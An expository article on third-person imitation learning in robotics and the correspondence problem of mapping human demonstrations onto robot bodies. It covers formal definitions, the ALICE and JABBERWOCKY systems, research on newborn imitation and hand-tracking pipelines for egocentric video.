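# Third-Person Imitation Learning and the Correspondence Problem Between Human and Robot Bodies

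## What a robot must work out when it learns by watching

In third-person imitation learning, a machine, usually a robot, learns a task by watching another agent do it. The learner is called the *imitator*, and the agent it watches, nearly always a person, is the *demonstrator*. The imitator gets no record of the demonstrator's actions expressed as actions of its own. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) gave the field its present name, but roboticists had by then spent well over a decade on its central difficulty, the correspondence problem. Because a human hand and a robot gripper move differently, imitation requires a *correspondence*, which pairs the states and actions of one with those of the other.

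A person at a kitchen counter sorts a bowl of eggs, putting the brown ones in one carton and the white ones in another. A robot with two arms, each ending in a gripper, receives a video of this and must then sort a new bowl. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested a similar task in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their robot's own data covered placing eggs in cartons, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour. To learn from the video, the robot or its designer must answer four questions.

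- Who is acting? The video is a grid of changing pixels. Some belong to the person's hands, others to the eggs, to a moving shadow, perhaps to a second person who reaches across for the salt. No pixel carries the label "demonstrator".
- What did they do? A hand closed around an egg, lifted it and set it down. The camera caught the positions but not the force of the grip.
- What did they want? Sorting by colour is the natural reading. If the brown eggs also happened to be the larger ones, sorting by size fits the video just as well.
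- What would the same thing be for the robot? It has no ring finger. It could copy the path of the wrist, the path of each egg, or only the final arrangement in the cartons.

The answers depend on each other. A robot that only has to reproduce the final arrangement can ignore most of the demonstrator's finger movements. If a robot mistakes the second person's arm for the demonstrator's, it will conclude that moving the salt was part of the task, and answering the other three questions well will not correct that error.

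### Decision processes, policies and rewards

Most of the literature states these questions in terms of a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, T, r, \gamma, \rho_0).$$

For the egg robot, $S$ is the set of possible states (where the eggs, cartons and arms are) and $A$ is the set of actions (the motor commands it can send). $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, including the chance that an egg slips. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step, for instance by giving one point when an egg lands in the carton for its colour. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later points count for less, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability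 of each starting state, such as how the eggs lie in the bowl.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write the reward function, and the robot uses trial and error to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$. In imitation learning, the robot learns from demonstrations instead of a reward function.

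Behavioural cloning, one of two classic ways to use demonstrations, treats them as pairs of states and correct actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. The egg robot would learn to predict the teacher's command from each arrangement of eggs and arms. The method is simple but brittle. If a bad grasp leaves an egg somewhere it never was in the demonstrations, the policy has no data for that situation, and its next prediction is likely to be worse.

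Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. This suits a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's, because a hand and a gripper can both earn reward for a well-sorted carton. But the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, and if size and colour always went together in the video, a reward based on size fits it as well as one based on colour. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish two ambiguities: several policies can explain the same demonstrations, and several reward functions can explain the same policy. The maximum-entropy method deals with the first by choosing the most random policy that fits the data, but it does not resolve the second.

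Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, organise the whole subject around this division between copying the demonstrator's behaviour and recovering its hidden objective, which is roughly what the demonstrator wanted.

### First-person and third-person demonstrations

Standard behavioural cloning needs demonstrations recorded as the robot's own states and actions. Engineers usually collect these through kinesthetic teaching or teleoperation, which *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) compares with passive observation. In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot's sensors log joint angles and torques. In teleoperation, the person controls the robot with a device such as a joystick or virtual-reality headset. Both methods give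 first-person demonstrations, meaning recordings of the robot's own body doing the task.

Ravichandar and colleagues say that recording demonstrations on the robot itself eliminates the correspondence problem, though it may be more exact to say that the teacher solves it. Someone who guides a two-jawed gripper around an egg has already worked out how two jaws can hold an egg, so the robot doesn't have to. That work takes time. In kinesthetic teaching, where the teacher moves the robot by hand, the quality of the data depends on how smoothly the teacher moves the arm, and the technique is poorly suited to legged robots and many-fingered hands. Teleoperation works with more complicated machines but needs an interface and sometimes lengthy training for its users. With both methods, the data remain tied to one body and one set of sensors.

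Third-person demonstrations require far less of the person, who just does the task. Stadie and colleagues define the learner's problem formally, with one Markov decision process for the demonstrator and another for the imitator. The imitator is given a set of traces from a demonstrator who acts optimally for an unknown reward $R_E$, and must use them to find a policy that is optimal for its own reward $R_\theta$. The definition does not specify how $R_E$ and $R_\theta$ are related. The relation seems obvious for packing eggs, because both rewards can count eggs in cartons, but much less so for a dance or a gesture. Standard behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning would apply directly only if somebody supplied a map from the demonstrator's observations and actions to the imitator's.

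Computer-vision researchers also use "first-person" to describe *egocentric video*, in which the person acting wears the camera. Kareer and colleagues recorded their egg sorting this way. Their data are still third-person in the sense used here, because the hands in the picture are human and the video contains no robot commands.

Some curated robot datasets are now about as large as curated human video datasets, so the gap is smaller than usually claimed. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,700 hours for Ego4D, a large collection of daily activities, 829 hours for EgoDex, which shows hands at work on tabletops, and about 3,500 hours for ABC130K, a recent set of demonstrations on two-armed robots. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that counting conventions differ too much for a strict comparison. Human data are far more plentiful when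 ordinary web video is included. One model in the tables of *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 38 million human clips. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) takes up the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that robotics has no comparable source of observations paired with action commands.

### Five kinds of mismatch

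This material is hard to use because the demonstrator and imitator differ in several ways, which authors group differently. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, separate differences in *embodiment* (an agent's body, sensors and possible actions) from differences in viewpoint, while *ImMimic* (2025) distinguishes a visual gap from an action gap. Dividing the differences into five kinds is more useful for telling methods apart.

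| Mismatch | In the egg example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The camera sits on the person's head; the robot's cameras sit elsewhere | One scene gives two different images |
| Appearance | The video shows skin and a sleeve; the robot sees metal | Visual features from one side may fail on the other |
| Body | Five fingers against two jaws, and a different reach | Some demonstrated poses do not exist for the robot |
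| Dynamics | The robot's arm is slower or carries a heavier load | The robot cannot reproduce the motion at the same pace |
| Missing action records | The egg rises, but the video holds no motor command or grip force | Behavioural cloning has no targets to fit |

Burnwal and colleagues express a change of viewpoint as $S^E \neq S^I$, meaning that the expert's and the imitator's state spaces differ, and their description of a different body includes the same inequality. This notation hides part of the difference between the two problems. A geometric transformation can often correct for a moved camera, but not for a gripper that has three fewer fingers than a human hand.

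A robot hand that looks human does not necessarily move like one. *ImMimic* measured the distance between robot and human motions on four tasks and found that the two grippers were closer on average (0.065 and 0.066) than the two dexterous hands (0.075 and 0.078). Domae and colleagues point out that a goal such as "lift the cup" can stay the same while a change in the number of fingers alters the grasp and the pattern of contact needed.

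Differences in dynamics are easy to overlook because the two bodies may look identical. A worn motor, a weak battery or a slippery floor is enough to cause one. The imitator then cannot always follow the demonstrated states in sequence, so some methods match only how often each state occurs. Torabi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two agents circle a ring at the same speed in opposite directions. Both visit every state equally often, so matching frequencies cannot distinguish their behavior. Comparing pairs of successive states can, but it again requires the imitator to be able to make the same transitions.

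The biggest difference between human video and robot data is that human video lacks recorded actions. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) notes that robot recordings pair each observation with an action, $(o_t, a_t)$, whereas human video usually gives a sequence of observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and perhaps a caption. Better hand tracking only partly helps. Wang and colleagues point out that images do not fully determine contact forces or friction, which matter when handling a fragile object such as an egg.

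Early experiments could deal with these mismatches nearly one at a time. Stadie and colleagues used simple simulated tasks in which the camera angle differed by about 40 degrees, or a pole had a different colour. A robot that learns from a person in a kitchen has to handle all five mismatches at once.

In a late 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort the methods for learning from egocentric video by what they extract from it: demonstrations converted to a robot's format, readable signals such as hand positions, general visual features, or learned codes and predictions that stand in for the missing actions. Many of these methods feed a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They find that all of the methods still need something to connect the human data to the particular robot, usually robot data.

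Results vary widely with the task. For *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026), Gu, Gupta and colleagues filmed six people doing ten tabletop tasks, with three cameras around the table and one on the performer's helmet, and tested the learners in a simulated copy of the scene. With no stray objects on the table, the best method closed a drawer in every trial, but the best score was about 12% for stacking three cups and about 22% for putting toys in a basket. When the team rebuilt some of the tasks with a real robot, the methods' scores correlated strongly with the simulated ones (0.92), so the simulator probably did not cause the low scores. Harder versions of the benchmark add distractor objects, but the benchmark does not test whether a learner can tell which of two people to imitate.

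### The older list of questions

Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Agent-Based Perspective on Imitation*, proposed treating imitation as the behaviour of an autonomous agent among other agents. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, listed the five questions that follow from this view: who, when, what and how to imitate, and how to judge whether an imitation succeeded. They complained that robotics research had mostly addressed only how to imitate, for one robot and one task at a time.

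"Who" on this list includes choosing which of several agents is worth imitating, as well as finding the person in the picture. "What" covers the demonstrator's motions and aims, and "how" includes the correspondence problem. The four egg questions leave out "when" and the standard of success, largely because the experimenters settle both in advance. Kareer and colleagues recorded egg sorting as separate, repeated episodes, so their robot never had to notice that the demonstrator had stopped sorting and started a phone call. They also fixed the score as the number of eggs in the right place.

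Over the years, the choice of whom to imitate has moved from the robot to the engineer. Alissandrakis and colleagues leave it to the imitating agent. Osa and colleagues instead ask "Who should demonstrate?", which the engineer answers when planning the system. Giving the engineer this choice is sensible, and it has let the field concentrate on bodies and actions.

Robotics assumes designers who can say what a human is. They give the camera to a particular person, run software with a built-in model of the hand's shape, and specify which part of the hand corresponds to the gripper. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, faces a version of the problem in which this help may be missing. Even the assistance game, a formal model of a machine that serves a human whose reward function it must learn, starts with one player labeled as the human. A machine that builds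 its own model of the world may use an *ontology*, a set of kinds and variables, in which no single item corresponds to a person, and it may later replace that model with a better one. If nobody can identify a variable as the human, could anything in the machine's data pick out the one it should learn from, and would that choice still hold after the model changed?

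## What makes two behaviours in different bodies count as the same

Whether a robot has copied a person depends on what counts as a copy, which can be unclear even between two people. If a demonstrator raises her left arm, someone facing her could copy her by raising the left arm or, as in a mirror, the right. If she picks up a brush, the other person could pick up the same brush or another of the same type. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use these cases in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* to show that even very similar bodies allow several correspondences, and that each way of copying assumes one of them.

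Copying also depends on what causes the resemblance. Nehaniv (2007), in *Nine billion correspondence problems*, adapts a four-part definition from Mitchell, under which a behaviour C copies another behaviour M if an organism or machine produces C, C is similar to M, the agent had to register M in order to produce C, and C is designed to resemble M. This excludes coincidences, such as two strangers who both open umbrellas when it starts to rain. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as similar, which is the hard part when comparing a hand with a gripper.

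### A relation between states and a relation between actions

In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's informal statement of the correspondence problem, an observed behaviour takes the demonstrator from a starting state through a sequence or hierarchy of subgoals. The imitator must find and carry out actions of its own that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal can be a state, an action or an effect on the surroundings. The demonstrator need not have it in mind, so even bacteria that follow a gradient towards food have goals in this sense.

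For the formal version, let $X$ be the imitator's possible states and $\Sigma$ its elementary actions, and let $Y$ and $\Delta$ be the demonstrator's. States include the surroundings as well as the body. A star stands for finite sequences, so $\Sigma^*$ contains every series of actions the imitator could perform. A correspondence consists of a relation between states, $\Phi \subseteq X \times Y$, and a relation between action sequences, $\Psi \subseteq \Sigma^* \times \Delta^*$, such that

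$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and }\ (s,t)\in\Psi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi .$$

Here $xs$ is the state the imitator reaches by performing $s$ from state $x$. In words, corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. Suppose "jaws around an egg" corresponds to "fingers around an egg", and the robot's lifting motion corresponds to the person's. Then "egg in the air, held by jaws" must correspond to "egg in the air, held by fingers". If the jaws crush the egg on the way up, these pairings do not form a correspondence.

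The definition uses sequences because one action in one body may take several in another. A small robot, for example, may need three steps to cover one human stride. The definition also uses relations, which are looser than one-to-one maps, because a robot can nod or wave recognisably with a different number of joints from a person. One human joint may therefore correspond to several robot joints, or several human joints to one robot joint. A correspondence can also be partial, since a robot that copies a person's arm movements needs no rule for legs, which it may not have.

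Louis Herman's experiments with dolphins show that behaviours can correspond even between very different bodies. As Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe them, a person's waving of bent forearms corresponded to a dolphin's wiggling of its pectoral fins, and a person's pushing her body partly out of the water corresponded to a dolphin's leap. The head corresponded to the head, and human legs corresponded to the tail, both when the demonstrator raised them out of the water and when she slapped them on the surface. Because two legs correspond to one tail, this part of the relation is not one-to-one. The experimenters never told the dolphins which correspondence they had in mind, yet the dolphins largely followed it. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn take this as strong evidence of a partial solution to the correspondence problem, though they do not conclude that the dolphins are aware of it.

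*Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2007) represents such body maps as matrices that link the joints of one body to those of the other. A row with two non-zero entries could let two legs control one tail, a row of zeros could leave a joint out, and a minus sign could reverse a movement.

### Three cells and a lamp

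The condition on $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ excludes surprisingly little. The following example is an original calculation and does not come from Nehaniv and Dautenhahn.

The demonstrator and the imitator each stand on their own row of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each can move left (L) or right (R). An agent that walks into the wall at either end stays where it is.

The identity map pairs each cell with the cell of the same number and each action with the action of the same name, and it satisfies the condition. The mirror map, which pairs cell 1 with cell 3, cell 2 with cell 2, and L with R, also satisfies it. If the demonstrator moves left from cell 3 to cell 2, the imitator moves right from cell 1 to cell 2, and the map pairs cell 2 with cell 2. If the demonstrator walks into the left wall, the imitator walks into the right one, and neither moves.

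Two useless relations also satisfy the rule. The empty relation does because it contains no pairs that could break it. The relation that pairs every state of one agent with every state of the other, and likewise every action sequence, does because it already contains any pair that the agents' actions could produce.

Fixing the actions in advance removes most of this freedom. Suppose we pair L with L and R with R. The nine pairs of cells give $2^9 = 512$ possible state relations, but only ten satisfy the condition. One is empty. The other nine all contain the identity, because two moves left bring both agents to cell 1 from any starting cells, and moving right then takes them to cells 2 and 3 together. Only the identity gives each cell exactly one partner.

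We now leave the actions open again and put a lamp in cell 3 of both rows. We require that an agent at its lamp correspond only to an agent at its lamp.

| Relation | Satisfies the condition | Agrees about the lamp | Gives every demonstrator state and action a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror | Yes | No, it pairs cell 3 with cell 1 | Yes |
| Empty | Yes | Yes, because it has no pairs to check | No |
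| Everything with everything | Yes | No | Yes |

The lamp rules out the mirror map and the everything relation. Ruling out the empty relation also requires that every demonstrator state and action have a partner. With that requirement, the identity is the only state relation left, even if a single demonstrator action may correspond to a long sequence. Because of the lamp, cell 3 can only correspond to cell 3. The demonstrator's R leads to the lamp from cell 2 but not from cell 1, so the imitator's matching sequence must reach the lamp from every partner of cell 2 and from no partner of cell 1. Cells 1 and 2 therefore have different partners. They cannot be swapped, because any sequence of moves that takes the imitator from cell 1 to the lamp also takes it there from cell 2.

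The relation between actions is still not unique, because L can correspond to L or to the sequence L, R, L, which has the same result from every cell.

The lamp's position determines which maps satisfy the condition. If both lamps were in the middle cell, the identity and the mirror map would be tied. If the imitator's lamp were in cell 1 and the demonstrator's in cell 3, only the mirror map would satisfy the condition, whatever the actions were called. Someone also had to decide that a lamp must correspond to a lamp. If the imitator's row had a bell instead, the condition would not determine whether the bell matches the lamp. Later uniqueness theorems give general conditions under which the structure of two tasks rules out ties between maps.

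### Error and granularity

Because many correspondences are possible, the formal problem also includes a way to rank attempts. The imitator divides the observed behaviour into action sequences $t_1, \dots, t_k$, which take the demonstrator from state $y_0$ through states $y_1, \dots, y_k$. It then looks for a correspondence, and for action sequences $s_1, \dots, s_k$ of its own from a corresponding start $x_0$, that make the total error

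$$\sum_i d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big)$$

as small as possible. The error measure $d$ expresses how far each step of the copy is from the original. The number of steps $k$ is the granularity, or how finely the imitator has to match.

These two choices separate several kinds of copying that biologists and psychologists had already named. If $d$ counts only actions, a robot does best by reproducing the demonstrator's movements, even if every egg stays in the bowl. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn classify this as mimicry. If $d$ counts only states, the robot can move in any way that takes the eggs through the right places, which is emulation. In goal emulation, $k$ is low and the imitator matches only an aim attributed to the demonstrator, such as a sorted carton. Imitation in the narrow sense requires both actions and states to match at a fine grain. A designer can also force particular subgoals by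 making the error zero when the robot reaches them and very high when it does not.

### ALICE: a library of matching moves

ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments) builds a correspondence from experience. In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) tested it on a simulated chessboard, using the pieces as bodies with different and exactly known limits. A Queen takes a random walk, and another piece starts from the same square and tries to follow.

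ALICE keeps a library that maps each demonstrator action seen so far to one or more action sequences for the imitator. When a new action appears, a generating method proposes a sequence to add to the library. In the chess experiments, this method greedily picked the move that most reduced the distance to the target square, and repeated this until no move reduced it. ALICE also searches the imitator's history. If two to four past moves together had the same effect as a known demonstrator action, it adds them to the library as an alternative.

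The Knight needs this second source because the greedy method can't get it to the square directly to its east. That takes three hops, and no first hop brings the Knight closer. But a Knight that has wandered around the board for a while has probably made the right three hops by accident.

In each run the Queen made 3,000 moves, which the imitator saw as 300 sequences of ten. With the greedy method alone, the Knight reached fewer than 20% of its target squares on average and did not improve. With ALICE it became almost perfect, and the difference was highly significant after about 75 sequences. The remaining errors seemed to occur near the edges, where the board had no room for a stored detour. When Alissandrakis and colleagues moved the same walk to the middle of a 100-by-100 board, the errors disappeared once the library had enough entries. ALICE gave the Bishop no noticeable benefit. A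 Bishop can only stand on squares of one colour, so it can never reach the other half of the board.

The choice of distance can decide whether a piece moves at all. A Rook's target might lie three squares east and three squares north. Under the Hamming distance, $|x|+|y|$, the target is six away, and the Rook reaches it by moving three squares east, which halves the distance, then three north. Under the infinity norm, $\max(|x|,|y|)$, the target is three away and no single Rook move reduces that, so the greedy Rook stays put. Averaged over whole walks, the choice of distance did not significantly change the scores, but it did change the routes. Granularity also changed the routes. A Bishop that matches each of the Queen's stops leaves a very different trail from one that matches only the final square.

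Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, moved ALICE to simulated arms that draw on a flat surface. An action metric compared changes in joint angle, a state metric joint positions, and an effect metric the painted strokes. In one test the imitator began with the demonstrator's body, three segments of 20 units each, and its middle segment shrank by a unit after every attempt until it was 10 units long. Under the action metric the imitator drew a smaller version of the demonstrator's pattern. Under the state metric it tried to preserve the pattern's shape by adopting similar poses. The effect metric gave very poor results when the imitator's segments were shorter than the demonstrator's, because the imitator could not draw long enough strokes.

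These experiments also show why the definition requires a corresponding starting state. Arms that returned to the demonstrator's initial pose after each attempt had errors many times smaller than arms that continued from wherever they had stopped. An arm that never reset could drift into poses unrelated to the pattern.

### JABBERWOCKY: copying a person's effects on objects

JABBERWOCKY applies these ideas to a human demonstrator. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues used motion sensors to record a person moving three coloured blocks around a surface 50 cm square. They ignored the person's arms and posture because they assumed people would mostly want a household robot to copy what happens to objects. The system reduces the recording to critical points, where a block's direction or orientation changes by more than a set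 threshold. It then calculates where the imitator's blocks, which start in a different layout, should go and turns the result into commands for a particular robot.

Whether two behaviours count as the same depends on the rule for comparing movements. Suppose the demonstrator pushes a block from 10 cm to 20 cm along one edge, and the imitator's block starts at 35 cm. Let $X_D$ and $X_I$ be the starting positions of the demonstrator's and imitator's blocks, and $X_D'$ and $X_I'$ their final positions.

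| Metric | Where the imitator's block should go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | $X'_I = X_I + (X'_D - X_D)$ | 45 cm |
| Absolute position | $X'_I = X'_D$ | 20 cm |
| Mirror displacement | $X'_I = X_I - (X'_D - X_D)$ | 25 cm |

On a two-dimensional surface, the mirror rule reverses both coordinates, so it produces a half-turn rather than a reflection. Another metric, relative position, places the block so that the three blocks form a triangle with the same angles as the demonstrator's. Relative displacement and absolute position lead to the same place if both layouts start out the same, but if the layouts differ, no single movement can satisfy every metric.

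Alissandrakis and colleagues assigned absolute position to the red block, relative displacement to the green one and relative position to the blue one, then tested these choices on two simulated bodies. One was an arm that picked up and placed blocks, and the other was a set of three small wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks. Both matched the chosen effects, although the wheeled robots could not also have matched a block's orientation while driving.

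The system's design includes a module for deciding what to imitate, but in these experiments the team supplied the metrics and the rule for finding subgoals by hand. They also warned that there might be no single correct choice. *Kinematics correspondence as inexact graph matching* (2025) describes the other half of the problem, how one body maps onto another, as still unresolved.

### Whether a match depends on who is judging

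Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude from this freedom that whether one behaviour matches another seems "very much a subjective issue". In their view, whether a correspondence is good depends on the observer, who may be the demonstrator, the imitator or a third party. They likewise hold, in *The Correspondence Problem* (2002), that one must identify a mapping between the two bodies before judging whether an animal has learned a behaviour socially.

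One of their examples is an imaginary bird that learns an ultrasonic call from a dog whistle. A person can't hear either sound and needs the right equipment to compare them. This is weak support for the conclusion, since two observers would stop disagreeing once both had the equipment. The raised arm is a better example, because two observers can know everything about both bodies and still disagree about whether the imitator should have raised the left arm or the right. They can disagree in the same way about whether the block should end up at 45 cm or at 20 cm.

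Some roboticists treat people's opinions as evidence of a good match. *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024) compares numerical measures of similarity between human and robot motion with users' survey answers to find out which measures agree best.

The best reply is that some correspondences predict behaviour better and transfer to more situations than others, whoever is judging. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn themselves point out that a detailed correspondence like the dolphins' is reusable, because it produces successful copies in many situations. They also propose that scientists treat different correspondences and error measures as competing models of an animal and check which one predicts what the animal does. Suppose one model pairs the trainer's legs with the dolphin's tail and another pairs them with its fins. When the trainer slaps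 her legs on the water for the first time, the models make different predictions, and the dolphin's response is evidence for one of them.

Prediction also rules out the useless relations in the three-cell example. If the demonstrator is in cell 1, the everything relation allows the imitator to be in any cell, the empty relation allows none, and the identity and the mirror map each allow exactly one. If the imitator is an animal that already copies, watching which way it moves will also distinguish the identity from the mirror map. A robot that has not yet copied anyone has no such record, so it can only check whether a map correctly relates the results of its own actions to the results of the demonstrator's. Both maps do so perfectly on the row without a lamp.

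An experiment with ALICE provides some evidence of transfer. Alissandrakis and colleagues had an arm with two long segments copy an arm with three short ones, then had another three-segment arm copy the two-segment arm. The middle arm drew something visibly different, yet the last arm reproduced the original pattern perfectly. This would be hard to explain if the correspondence existed only in an observer's opinion. But the team chose the action metric for both copying steps, and they caution that a middle arm with a less suitable body could distort the pattern too much to pass it on.

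So the observer has a role, but a narrower one than "subjective" suggests. Somebody has to choose what should match, such as joint angles, block positions or lamps. After that, how well a given correspondence predicts and transfers is a matter of fact. For example, a Bishop cannot reach a square of the wrong colour, whichever of the three distances is used and whoever judges the match. But successful prediction cannot settle what should match. It can establish that a dolphin uses its tail to match a person's legs, but not whether the trainer would have preferred the fins.

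### How people might solve the problem

Designers supplied the metrics for ALICE and JABBERWOCKY. People learn to copy each other without a designer to supply one, and psychologists disagree about how. Facial imitation is the hardest to explain, because a baby can see an adult's tongue but not its own. In robotics terms, the baby needs a correspondence between movements it sees and movements it feels.

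Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore proposed that humans are born with a system that represents seen and felt movements in common terms, so that an infant can compare its own movement with an adult's and correct it. In 1977 they reported that infants two to three weeks old copied facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue or opening the mouth. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022) traces the popular idea of a hardwired module for imitation to this work.

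Cecilia Heyes and Elizabeth Ray proposed instead that people learn the correspondence by association. Alissandrakis and colleagues, who modelled part of ALICE on this theory, describe two kinds of link. "Vertical" links connect the sight of a small unit of action with the motor command for it, much as ALICE's library does, and "horizontal" links chain the units into a sequence. A vertical link forms when an infant sees and performs the same action at the same time. For facial actions, this requires a mirror or an adult who copies the infant.

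Newborns offer a test because they have had almost no time to form such associations. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, pooled 336 effect sizes from 26 papers, with a literature search that ran to September 2019. On average, newborns produced a gesture more often after seeing it than in control conditions, and the effect was fairly large (0.68 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96).

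The average is hard to interpret because results varied widely between studies. None of thirteen proposed differences in method, such as the infant's posture or the length of the demonstration, explained the variation, but the researchers' institution did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation and the others did not. Studies with less precise estimates also tended to report larger effects, a typical sign that small studies with negative results have gone unpublished. Davis and colleagues leave two explanations open. Newborns may imitate under conditions that nobody has identified, or they may not imitate, in which case the positive results would come from the many choices researchers can make when they score and analyse infant behaviour.

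The largest study points towards the second explanation. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants between one and nine weeks of age and found no imitation of any of nine gestures. Critics replied that the infants stuck out their tongues more often at an adult who did so than at one who opened her mouth, a classic comparison in this field. But as Scientific American reported, the infants stuck out their tongues just as often in response to the other seven gestures. A study that used only the classic comparison would have counted the tongue movements as imitation. Oostenbroek also co-authored the meta-analysis, which matters a little because results in this field vary by laboratory, but leaving out the 2016 study did not significantly change the pooled estimate.

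Some studies still report that newborns imitate. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) analysed video of 42 newborns up to three days old frame by frame and concluded that they imitated tongue protrusion, a head tilt and finger gestures. Davis and colleagues argue that even if such findings hold up, an ability this hard to produce in the laboratory is unlikely to be a foundation for human social life. The evidence for newborn imitation is currently too uncertain to show that people are born with a solution to the correspondence problem.

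Doubts about newborn imitation do not prove the associative theory, because an ability can appear later and still be partly innate. Some direct support for the theory comes from a 2023 study by Samuel Essler and colleagues, which followed infants over time. LMU's report on the study, *Origin of cultural learning*, describes evidence that infants learn to imitate by being imitated. When a parent copies a baby's expression, the baby feels a movement while seeing the same movement on another face, which is the pairing the theory requires.

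More recently, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, had four-month-olds spend time in front of a mirror every day for two weeks. Afterwards, the infants showed more activity in the sensorimotor cortex, which handles touch and movement, when they watched facial actions. This fits the idea that they had learned to link seeing an action with doing it. But they did not copy the faces any more than before, so either two weeks was too short or forming the link is not enough to make a baby copy.

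## How systems find the demonstrator in a video

Before a robot can match a person's movements with its own, it has to find that person in the video. If the person wears the camera, robotics pipelines treat the hands in view as the wearer's. If the camera stands across the room, software detects a human shape, tracks it from frame to frame and fits a digital body to it. Both methods depend heavily on people having arranged or selected recordings in which the demonstrator is obvious.

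### The person wearing the camera

A camera on someone's head or chest gives a close view of what that person is doing. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) points out that the wearer's intentions and attention drive the camera's movements, and that her hands and the objects she handles are often in the middle of the picture. However, *Analysis of Hand Segmentation in the Wild* (2018) notes that the picture may not include the wearer's face and shoulders, which could help software locate her hands.

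With some recording equipment, the system doesn't need to search the video for the demonstrator. In *EgoKit* (2026), a headset tracks its own position and 26 hand joints, so each recording includes the wearer's hand movements. Ordinary video lacks this data, so the pipeline has to estimate the hands' positions from the pixels.

NVIDIA's *EgoHand* (2026) is a hand-pose estimator. A separate detector first draws a box around each hand and labels it left or right. The estimator receives the cropped image, along with the box's position and the camera's lens settings, because cropping removes information about where the hand was in the full image. A neural network then predicts the wrist's orientation, the bend of each finger, the hand's shape and proportions, and the wrist's position in space. A digital hand model with 25 joints converts these numbers into a surface and a set of joint positions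 $J_j$ relative to the wrist.

The last step lines the digital hand up with the picture. A second branch of the network predicts where each joint appears in the image, $\hat q_j$. Holding the estimated depth $Z$ fixed, the system shifts the hand sideways and vertically to minimise

$$\sum_j \left\| \pi\big(J_j + (T_x, T_y, Z)\big) - \hat q_j \right\|^2 ,$$

plus a small term for numerical stability. Here $\pi$ projects a point in space onto the image, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the shifts. This step can't correct a wrong depth. From a single camera, a small hand nearby can look the same as a large hand further away.

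NVIDIA trained the estimator on 14 million images from about 49 hours of synthetic video, 63 hours of footage from head-mounted cameras and 16 hours of motion capture. The team animated the synthetic hands with recordings from people wearing sensor gloves, and the motion-capture performers wore small markers on their hands, so someone had already chosen whose hands to measure before training began.

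On three datasets that NVIDIA left out of training, its estimator's average joint error relative to the wrist was 13.1, 17.2 and 18.8 mm. HaMeR, an older estimator, had an error of 58.0 mm on the third dataset. Errors in the wrist's own position were larger, averaging between 23.5 and 36.1 mm. All these tests gave the estimator correct boxes around the hands, so they don't measure mistakes about whether a hand is present or whose it is.

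Video adds further sources of error. Wang and colleagues warn that hidden fingers, uncertain depth and camera-tracking mistakes can distort the estimated path of a hand and any robot actions derived from it.

### Telling the wearer's hands from someone else's

The assumption that every visible hand belongs to the camera wearer fails when another person reaches into view. *Egocentric Hand Detection Via Dynamic Region Growing* (2017) criticised earlier methods for making this assumption, and instead used differences between hand motion and camera motion to find hands. This approach finds more hands, but motion alone does not show whose they are.

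Many current pipelines discard the difficult clips. *RynnVLA-001* (2025) rejects a video if software finds a face in it, because a face suggests that someone else was filming. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) removes videos in which other people's hands are prominent, since these can break the link between what the camera wearer sees and how the hands move. This and other filtering cut a collection of about 20,000 hours to about 10,000.

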